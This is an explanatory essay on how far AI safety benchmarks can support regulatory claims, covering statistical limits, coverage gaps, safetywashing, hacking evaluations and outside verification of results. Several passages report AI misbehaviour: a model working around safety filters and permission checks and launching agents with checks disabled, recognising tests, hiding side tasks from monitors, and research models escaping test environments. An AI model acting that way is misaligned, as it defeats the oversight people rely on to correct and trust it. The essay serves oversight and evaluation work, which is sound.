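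Developers can avoid this confusion by saying which version they tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products built on the same trained model. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted customers, has fewer safeguards, so only its results can support a claim that the trained model lacks a capability.

The card also shows that the first argument covers fewer dangers as models improve. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company can therefore no longer argue that the model is unable to do this, so it relies on Fable's safeguards. It still argues, with some uncertainty, that the model doesn't meet a higher threshold, which is replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

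Success on a test doesn't always prove an ability outside it. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 trained not to refuse scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Those are fair reasons not to treat the score as proof of danger, but a saturated test also can't show that a model falls below the threshold.

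### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose a model gets through a safety benchmark of n requests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p and the answers are independent, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution to

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so p is about 3/n. If a test has no failures in n trials, the failure rate could therefore still be up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

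| Clean answers | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures per million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 2,500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These figures are upper limits, so the true rate could be far lower. A single failure in 1,200 answers would raise the limit from 0.25% to about 0.40%.

Some of the behaviour that worries developers is too rare for a test of this size to detect reliably. When Anthropic monitored use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it caught the model working around safety filters and broken permission checks, and occasionally starting other agents with the checks switched off. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored completions. A test of 1,200 tasks would have at least an 89% chance of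 missing behaviour that rare, even if the tasks were typical of the company's work. But at a rate of one in 10,000, a hundred million completions would include about 10,000 cases.

The limit is also too low when the test items are similar. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), describes a set of tests in which models had the chance to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The set consisted of many variants of only three scenarios. If a model treats every variant of a scenario alike, a thousand clean runs amount to three observations, for which the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%.

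### Why real requests aren't similar

The 3/n limit applies only to requests chosen in the same way as those in the test. Even users with no malicious intent can send requests of a kind the test didn't sample, for example by writing in another language, attaching a long document or returning to a subject after fifty messages.

Stanovsky and colleagues measured how much wording alone affects scores. They took 160 dangerous requests based on AIR-Bench, wrote each in 20 ways without changing what it asked for, and sent every version to 11 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. For most of the models, the scores for the best and worst wordings were at least 5 points apart. For Mixtral 8x7B, the gap was up to 20 points.

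A five-point range across 20 wordings means that a typical wording moved the total by only about 1.3 points, or two requests in 160, because the highest and lowest of 20 scores typically lie about 3.7 standard deviations apart. Chance doesn't fully explain these differences, since in the median case 11 of 45 pairs of wordings gave significantly different results, and chance alone would produce two or three.

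A regulator comparing average refusal rates could tolerate errors of that size, but an attacker needs only one wording that works and can keep trying. The 1,200 clean answers are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.25%. If each attempt independently has that chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 277 attempts and a 92% chance within 1,000. The attacker can then reuse that wording or post it online, so the average failure rate no longer matters. A company that runs the model on its own computers can notice someone sending hundreds of variations and close the account, but nobody can do that when the attacker runs a downloaded copy.

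Some researchers now report a worst case alongside the average. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on existing benchmark items. The researchers rewrote each item in four ways and placed it in a simulated work setting with documents and earlier messages. When they counted only each model's worst answer to each item, scores fell by 14 to 37 points.

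Taking the worst of five answers would lower the score even if the wording made no difference. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering safely each time would give five safe answers in a row only 59% of the time, a fall of 31 points. The study's figures therefore don't show how much of the drop comes from rewording. They are still relevant to misuse, because an attacker can also try five times. Some rewrites may also have changed the request itself, since a human rater judged that only 83% of a sample tested the same harm as the original.

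### Which dangers the tests cover

Benchmark results can't show a danger that the benchmark doesn't test for. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared popular benchmarks with the EU's Code of Practice, which lists abilities and tendencies for developers to consider when they assess systemic risk. They chose five benchmarks that appeared in public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google: MMLU, BBQ, Big Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard questions written by experts. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions.

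There were too many questions to label by hand, so the researchers used a language model. Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions, choosing from 13 capabilities and 9 propensities. The researchers then compared three models' labels with the experts' and picked Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement.

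| What the question tests | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | about 105,000 |
| Discriminatory bias | about 56,000 |
| Lack of reliability | about 36,000 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
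| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned reliability. A question can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The paper describes the 61.6% as a share of the questions relevant to regulation, but its counts give that figure only if the total includes every question. The hallucination share ranged from 7% in BBQ, a test of social bias, to 93% in TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions.

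The hallucination count relies on a loose definition. More than 80% of it comes from MMLU, where the method treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, but a student can pick the wrong date for a battle in a multiple-choice exam without inventing anything. The paper also classifies 88.2% of the questions as bearing on harmful manipulation, mostly by counting questions about hallucination and bias.

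Some of the labels are probably wrong. Gemini marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use abilities harmfully, exactly as many as it marked for hallucination. Three-quarters of an academic exam seems unlikely to test that, and the experts' sample included only 30 questions from it. But this error makes coverage look better than it is, so it doesn't cast doubt on the zeros, and general-knowledge questions are unlikely to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

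The zeros apply only to these six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics tests, and a set of biosecurity tests that they had found in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. They also acknowledge that companies use specialist evaluations, often confidential ones by outside organisations such as METR. By September 2026, Anthropic's system card had sections on exploiting software flaws, biological weapons, speeding up AI research and evading safeguards. The study is therefore good evidence that a high score on MMLU or BBQ provides almost no information about catastrophic risk, but it gives little reason to think that nobody tests for such risk.

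In newer work with broader coverage, Emmerson and colleagues found public benchmarks for all four of the Code's main systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. They warn that coverage is still uneven. They used 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks, or about 300 per risk, and even a perfect result on 300 independent items would be consistent with a failure rate of 1%.

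The researchers also asked 21 people to explore the public dashboard that displays the results. Twenty said they understood what a score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. This was a small convenience sample, but one would expect this misunderstanding when a table gives a company a grade for "systemic risk".

### Safety scores that follow ability

A safety benchmark can cover the right subject and still mostly measure how capable a model is. To test for this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined 12 capability benchmarks into a single score for each of 26 chat models, using the same statistical method as the index later proposed for the EU. This capability score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability score's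 ranking, where 1 means an identical order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with capability. Among tests of "alignment" with human preferences, the correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. The two alignment tests had almost the same correlations with the amount of computation used in training, 0.80 and 0.62. A company could therefore train a bigger model, get a higher "alignment" score and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

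The two examples are less damaging than they sound. Few people would treat Chatbot Arena's popularity votes as a safety test. Also, with 26 models, the 95% interval for the Arena's correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.8, so the true value could be below 0.4, which Ren and colleagues consider low.

A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models probably give fewer wrong drug doses, which makes patients safer. But the developer can't use a good score on such a test to claim it did something extra for safety. The correlation also affects any law that uses the test. Under Vanschoren's proposal for two triggers, a safety benchmark that mostly tracked capability would mainly flag weak models.

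Prandi and colleagues cited Ren and colleagues' 2024 paper as evidence that general ability and scale often explain high safety scores. That claim is slightly stronger than a correlation can support, and more recent results show that more capable models don't always get higher safety scores. Mythos 5.1 outperforms Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's capability tests, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. This is one comparison within one company, and it doesn't show how strongly today's safety benchmarks correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues recommend publishing that correlation with every new safety benchmark, which would answer the question with little extra work.

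Emmerson and colleagues deal with ability in a different way, by letting the reader decide how much it should count against a model. If s is a model's safety score, c its capability score and w the weight the reader gives to capability, their formula is

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w.

With w at one half, a capable model that usually refuses (s = 80, c = 60) and a weak model that usually complies (s = 40, c = 20) both score 56.6. An official would want to treat them differently, because the first needs safeguards that nobody can remove and the second needs monitoring in case someone makes it more capable. The combined score doesn't show whether a model's rating comes from refusal or from low capability, so a developer should publish s and c separately even if it also publishes a total.

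### The case for safety benchmarks

Stanovsky and colleagues argue that, because benchmarks lack a causal theory like the one behind crash tests, benchmark-based regulation can't work without major scientific breakthroughs. Until then, they argue, approval based on benchmarks "will falsely certify unsafe systems".

The demand for a causal theory seems too strict. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials on large samples of patients show that they work. Trials can show this because their patients resemble later ones, and because patients don't look for ways to make the drug harm them. Similarly, a safety benchmark could support a claim about ordinary use if its requests were a fair sample of it. The demand for a causal theory is much better justified for deliberate misuse, where the attacker chooses the requests.

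Their alternative, human oversight for high-risk uses and warnings elsewhere, would probably protect patients better than a benchmark score would, especially with the audits of real output that they propose. But it has the same gap. It wouldn't stop someone at home from asking a general chatbot how to make a bomb, because no expert oversees the conversation and a warning won't deter them.

The opposing case is that safety benchmarks find harms that capability tests can't. A model could answer every question on a medical exam correctly and still encourage a suicidal teenager to self-harm, and the only way to find out is to send it the kind of messages such a teenager might write. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is designed to test for such harms. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang, Vanschoren et al., 2025) introduced its first full version. The benchmark covers hazards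 that mathematics and programming tests don't, including suicide and self-harm, hate, and child sexual exploitation.

AILuminate's history also suggests that people can improve these tests. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the developers of an earlier version, released in 2024, listed problems that might give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing these problems for AILuminate, and found many more problems over the following months. The contributors included staff of Meta and Google DeepMind, whose models such a benchmark would grade. Their involvement brings expertise, but it is also a reason for outsiders to check the test's design. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* argues that safety benchmarks should have to meet the same demands for transparency and fairness as the models they test.

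Vanschoren reports that many models fail AILuminate more than 10% of the time. This is useful to know, even if a pass would prove little, because it shows that those models give harmful answers to plain requests, without anyone trying to trick them. In their own experiment, Stanovsky and colleagues similarly used a safety benchmark to show that supposedly safe models will help with serious crimes. Their evidence is convincing because readers can interpret a harmful answer without a theory.

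A regulator could reasonably use a safety benchmark as a minimum standard and require a developer to explain or fix a bad result, but it shouldn't treat a good result as approval. It would also need more than an overall failure rate, because a 1% failure rate on insults is far less serious than one on nerve agents. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examined, among other things, whether existing benchmarks separate severe harms from mild ones, identify the risks they leave out, and test more than a single exchange.

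### What a lower hacking score proves

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and said it had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the reduction and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

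*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's staff noticed the model getting better at attacks as they trained it more, partly because of security material mixed into general data and partly because of security tasks in reinforcement learning. They removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. In the test, the model received the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, a short hint and up to three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

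Users can remove refusals from an open-weight model, so it makes sense to reduce the model's ability instead. Moonshot rightly compared K3.1 Pro with a version that had the same training but with the security data left in. K3.1 Pro had much more training than K3, so comparing those two models could not isolate the effect of removing the data. Few developers publish a comparison like Moonshot's.

But the achievement may be very small. The published accounts don't give the number of tasks, and the scores suggest that there weren't many. Moonshot also reported 85.7% for a rival model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The smallest test that could produce all four percentages has 21 tasks, of which the models would have solved 19, 17, 7 and 18, making the reduction two tasks. If two equally capable models differed on only two tasks, the same model would do better on both half the time. With 42 tasks the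 reduction would be four, and if the models differed on only those four, one model would do better on all of them an eighth of the time by chance. But the improvement over K3 is far too large to be luck.

Even if the reduction is real, an 81% score can't show that the model is unable to hack, because each task it solved required a successful hack. The released model is weaker than the one Moonshot could have released, but much stronger than its previous release. People who download it can also retrain it on security material, and the test doesn't measure how much effort that would take.

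Moonshot argues more modestly that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and so doesn't extend what AI can do in attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the released model. Its report, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), compares K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, on three simulated corporate networks called "cyber ranges". *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the full attack on one network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest range, although two newer OpenAI models have.

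A single successful attack shows that K3.1 Pro can carry out such attacks, though ten attempts are too few to say which model is better. AISI adds that the attacks might not work on a well-defended network, since the simulation had no active human defenders. The results fit Moonshot's claim that stronger closed models exist, but Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos 5 and blocks dangerous requests, whereas K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks and anyone can run it. A weaker model can still add to the risk by making dangerous capabilities available to people whom the developers of stronger models would have turned away.

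K3 was no more likely to refuse. In a joint test with AISI, NIST scored it at 32% on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that leading American models averaged 76.2% and that K3's safeguards didn't block the attacks. At that time, a developer could at least have argued that K3 was much less capable than its American rivals, but that argument held for only a few months.

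### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes a clean safety test weaker evidence because the model may behave differently in real use. It is now common enough that developers regularly report on it. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 said it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use. The company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic also calls the rates of awareness in Mythos 5 significant and says that the model doesn't always mention it, so counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a minimum for how often it is aware of a test.

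A developer can decline to rely on a test result if the model often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic did this in October 2025 with Claude Haiku 4.5, which had often recognised the blackmail and murder scenarios as tests. Anthropic withheld the full results and said, in the passage that Willison quotes, that it didn't trust them to represent behaviour in a real situation of that kind. This was honest, but it leaves outsiders without the figures. If Anthropic had published them with the rate of awareness, readers could have decided for themselves how much to discount them.

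The 3/n limit gives a rough estimate of that allowance. Suppose a model gives 1,200 clean answers but recognises the test in 30% of cases, and the answers in those cases aren't evidence of how it behaves in use. The upper limit on its failure rate, based on the other 840 answers, is then about 0.36% instead of 0.25%. If it recognises the test in 90% of cases, only 120 answers count and the limit rises to 2.5%. This assumes that the unrecognised requests are typical of real ones, but they may not be, because the requests that look least like a test may also be the mildest.

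Capability tests could also become less reliable if a model recognises a test of dangerous ability and deliberately does badly. Anthropic says its monitoring found no case of Mythos 5.1 doing this. Anthropic also found that the model was among the most capable it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. It takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

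Observing models outside formal scoring avoids part of the problem and has changed at least one developer's conclusions. In the September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It did so because of recent disclosures of incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, not because of a worse score on a safety benchmark.

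## How disclosed results can be checked

The public knows about those incidents only because the companies reported them. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for disclosing that research models had got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. But Holz adds that people outside the companies had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. Outsiders cannot reproduce or verify many benchmark results either.

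Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 20% of the tasks on a hacking test and concludes that the model needs no extra safeguards. That conclusion could be wrong if the testing software cut off the model's longer attempts, the testers made little effort to elicit its full ability, or the developer left out a second test on which the model did much better. A regulator has about six ways to check for such faults, and the ones that expose more of them generally need more access and more money.

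### Reporting templates

The easiest check is to require every report to include a standard list of details, because the developer already knows them. In the example, the developer would have to say how many attempts hit the output limit, so a reader would notice that the harness had cut them off. The list won't reveal an invented number or a second test that the developer never mentions.

AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, is the closest thing to a general American template. NIST published a first draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST asked commenters which practices are established and which are still emerging, so it doesn't regard the list as settled. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public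 Draft* (2026) drew attention to research on how reliably agents perform, which a single average score doesn't measure.

The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft and is written for outside evaluators. It recommends that they define what they are measuring before they start and state what the test leaves out. If they adjust the prompts, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. They should also compare an automatic grader's grades with human ones on a representative sample.

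According to the guide, models being compared should always be graded the same way, but they need not be given the same prompts. If the aim is to find out the most each model can do, a prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability.

The guide mostly covers capability tests. It excludes propensity tests, red teaming, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. NIST has started to address uplift studies with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for comment until 22 February. Neither body has yet produced comparable guidance for safety benchmarks, where developers' claims are hardest to interpret.

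Chemical and biological tests have a more specific reporting standard called STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025. Under STREAM, a developer should explain how each test relates to a real threat, how the test was built and graded, how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and how the results led to the developer's conclusion. The developer should also report how people did on the same tasks, because a model's score of 40% on questions about laboratory work is far more worrying if experts average 20% than if they average 90%.

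### Transcripts and code

A transcript records what the harness sent to the model, everything the model wrote or did, and the grader's verdict. With the transcripts and the harness code, an outsider can find faults that the developer didn't know about and so couldn't have reported in a template. Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro found copied repairs this way.

Few researchers publish such records. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that platforms for sharing detailed results already exist, but researchers have had little reason to do the work of cleaning, documenting and maintaining the results. It recommends that regulators and industry bodies create policies on sharing.

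A developer that chooses which transcripts to release can choose the flattering ones. To prevent this, the developer can deposit the whole set when it publishes the score, so that an official can later draw a random sample from records that nobody has been able to change. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of attempts, the official has to read about 300 transcripts, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes each. Another model could do a first pass, although it would also make mistakes.

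In the hacking example, the transcripts would show that the harness had cut off attempts that were going well. They might show that the scaffold was clumsy, but not how much better the model would have done with a good one. Transcripts are also the riskiest material to publish, since a successful attempt at a hacking or weapons task may contain working instructions.

### Rerunning the test

Anyone with an account, the test questions and enough money can rerun a public benchmark. The best-known disagreement is over o3's score on FrontierMath, which OpenAI reported as about 25% and Epoch AI as about 10%. Even if each test had used only 150 problems, the gap would be about three and a half standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. More likely, the two organisations tested different versions of the model under different conditions.

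The rerun showed that customers would have been wrong to expect the product they could buy to match OpenAI's figure. It didn't show that the figure itself was false, though that would arguably have been less useful for customers to know.

A small difference between a published score and a rerun proves much less than a large one. When Liu and Han reran difficult coding tasks without changing anything, about 13% of the outcomes reversed. At that rate, two honest runs of a 500-task test would differ by more than about three percentage points one time in twenty. A regulator that accused a developer of exaggeration because of a two-point gap would often be wrong.

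Companies can also make reruns difficult. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reviewed the policies of seven large AI companies. Researchers need accounts, which the company can restrict, and many companies block some of the requests a safety researcher would want to send. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a report from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, says researchers may also face claims for breach of contract or copyright infringement. Several commenters to the agency proposed a safe harbour, which would legally protect research into AI risks.

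A rerun through the public interface would also do little to check the developer's figure in the hacking example. The product's safeguards would probably block many of the tasks, so the tester would get a low score that seemed to confirm the figure. Contamination causes a similar problem, because a model that has memorised the answers will repeat them in the rerun.

### Held-out tests

Held-out tests are the best check for memorised answers. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, divided between a public practice set and a private official one. If a model does much better on the practice set than on the official one, its developer has probably trained it on the practice prompts or very similar ones.

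The private set doesn't have to be large. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% and leakage has added ten points to its score on a public test of 500 questions. About 250 private questions would be enough to detect the difference four times in five. This assumes the two sets are equally hard, which outsiders can't confirm without seeing the private one.

Governments have begun to run such tests. In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, which tests models on data they haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that process both images and text. Its first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Bennet's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (2026). The programme should help buyers in those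 fields, but it doesn't test whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

Test questions are hard to keep secret when an evaluator tests a closed model, because the evaluator normally sends them to the developer's own computers, where the company could record them. A contract can forbid recording, and the evaluator can replace the questions after each round, but experts have to write the replacements. Secrecy is easier with open-weight models because the evaluator can run them on its own machines.

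### The conflict between openness and test security

Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination but also hides its mistakes. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because it could inspect them. If only the test's owner can see the questions, a developer who scores badly cannot show that the answer key is wrong, and the same errors may have raised other developers' scores.

MLCommons had to settle this conflict for a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. They sent each request both plainly and in disguised versions. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. Publishing the prompts would have let outsiders check these figures, but it would also have given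 attackers a tested set of tools and let developers train their models on the exact wording. MLCommons divided the material as follows:

| Material | Public | For authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each model | Overall grade, and the change in safety under attack | Results for each kind of harm and each type of attack |
| Results for all eight models together | Figures for each kind of harm and broad type of attack | – |
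| Attacks | Broad types | Specific attacks, disguised prompts and code |
| Grading | Scoring rules and measured error rates | The grading models, their instructions and cut-offs |
| Records | – | Prompts, answers, human verdicts and scores |

Maple and colleagues judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically do, and treated every decision to publish as irreversible. For weapons capable of mass harm, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than the combined figure for all the models. They plan to release each model's results on child sexual exploitation later, because child-safety experts told them these would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

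They are also waiting until they can attach a margin of error. A result for one model on one kind of harm is based on only 24 original requests. If the true rate of unsafe answers were 20% and a model responded the same way to every version of a request, the standard error would be about 8 percentage points. If each request went through all eleven attacks in the final analysis and the model's answers were independent, it would be about 2.5 points. The real figure is presumably between the two. A correct sampling error would still leave out mistakes by the automatic grader, which tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.

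Withholding these results seems right, but combined figures can hide large differences between models. Safety fell by an average of 7.6 points across the eight models and by about 21 points among the three smallest. Assuming the average weights every model equally, the five larger ones hardly changed on average. Readers can see this because MLCommons publishes each model's overall results, but for weapons they can't tell whether all eight models became a little less safe or two became much worse.

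Reviewers with controlled access are supposed to check what the public can't see. So far, they have included an MLCommons member organisation that reviewed how the attacks worked. That is better than no review, but a reviewer with no connection to MLCommons would be more convincing, especially since the benchmark's authors include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

### Working inside the company

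An evaluator with privileged access can see what the public interface hides, which may include unreleased models, versions trained not to refuse, internal test results and the training data. In the hacking example, the evaluator could find the second test that the developer left out, then rerun the first with a better scaffold and no refusals. The evaluator could also find out how many model variants the developer tried before picking one.

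In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies called for "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the companies. Within days, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want each company to take in several evaluators with different expertise, and to let them report where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. They also want evaluators to control what they write and to disclose their methods, findings and the kind of access they had.

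OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them good choices and is glad the work is happening at all, but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's 12 September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under a separate White House accord. Anthropic made the pledge first, and Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether its approach will create meaningful oversight either.

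Even full access doesn't guarantee a useful result, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that it produces one. To produce evidence, an evaluator also needs a definite question, a test that could give an unwelcome answer, enough time before the release and the right to publish the findings. If an evaluator can open every file in the company but may publish only a sentence that the company has approved, readers still have to take that sentence on trust. It may be worse than no statement at all if they think that somebody independent has verified the score.

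Embedded evaluation carries risks for the company too. NTIA warns that outside access can expose trade secrets, weaken the controls that prevent misuse, and reveal private information about people in the data. A spy might also steal an embedded evaluator's laptop. The company can limit these risks by keeping the work on its own machines, but then it controls what the evaluator sees.

### A regulator's own test

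A regulator that runs its own tests can use the same harness and number of attempts for every company's model, instead of relying on the developer's settings or an evaluator the developer chose. It can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation, as AISI and NIST showed with the Kimi models. To test closed models, it needs either a voluntary agreement or a legal power like the one the European Commission now has.

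Computing for question-and-answer tests is fairly cheap. Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed a limit of $1,000 per test, so running six tests on one model from each of 15 developers would cost at most $90,000. The larger expense is people skilled at elicitation. Without them, a regulator could underestimate a model's abilities, and the developer could cite the low score in support of its own claim. Tests of weapons-related capabilities also need specialists and secure facilities. A model that deliberately does badly could fool even a skilled regulator.

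Governments partly avoid the staff shortage by working with companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Scale has the expertise to build such a test, but Meta bought a 49% stake in the company in 2025. An agency that used DualChem on one of Meta's models would need to be sure Meta hadn't seen the questions.

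A government test also does little for the public if the results stay secret, as they have under the White House's voluntary framework. Citizens then have to trust the government as well as the developer.

### Who is independent enough

The EU expects outside evaluators to do much of this work, so it has to decide which of them qualify. At a workshop in July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the subject, be skilled at assessing systemic risk, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts were broadly positive but raised concerns and asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence.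 The Office says its views may still change.

Scoring evaluators makes more sense than passing or failing them, because hardly any are ideal in both independence and testing experience. A university chemist with no ties to the industry may never have tested an AI agent, while the people who are best at such tests have often worked for or with the developers.

The most familiar difficulty is that evaluators can have a financial interest in the result. The Forum's letter proposes barring them from being owned or governed by AI companies, having other significant business with them, or taking any payment that depends on what they find. A flat fee would apparently be acceptable. These rules would remove the crudest incentive, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract would still have a reason not to annoy the client. A regulator could weaken that incentive by assigning evaluators itself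 and paying them from a charge on all developers.

Unpaid evaluators can depend on developers too. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes evaluators as the companies' subordinates because they need access to the companies' models to do any work. It adds that people see evaluation as cooperative only until the results call for something developers won't like. This seems too pessimistic about evaluators who can test open-weight models or who work under a legal mandate, but it fairly describes the position of evaluators a company has invited in, since the company can decline to invite them back.

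Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI catastrophes. Such ties don't make a measurement wrong, but an evaluator who expects catastrophe might choose different tests from one who doesn't. That is a good reason to use several evaluators and publish their methods.

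Leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Such a body would have more expertise than most governments and, if membership were compulsory, companies couldn't avoid its tests by switching evaluators. But its largest funders would also have the most to lose from strict tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

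### Checking under California's law

California's approach to AI regulation depends heavily on such checks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published before SB 53, called the idea "trust but verify". It cited the tobacco industry as a warning that companies can distort public understanding even when good evidence exists, and concluded that transparency needs independent verification. SB 53 mostly requires transparency rather than verification. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, argues that without a robust requirement for outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only against fairly egregious violations.

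The state went further in September 2026, when the governor signed two bills described by CIO Dive. One sets out how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, and the other creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. Both help companies that want an audit find a credible auditor.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, advises California on implementing SB 53. It defends the law's basic division of labour, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they know the most about their models, and public bodies verify it. The report sees this as a way to avoid choosing between acting early, which may lock in bad rules, and waiting, which may leave people exposed to serious harm. But it says the state must strengthen its system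 for evaluating models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

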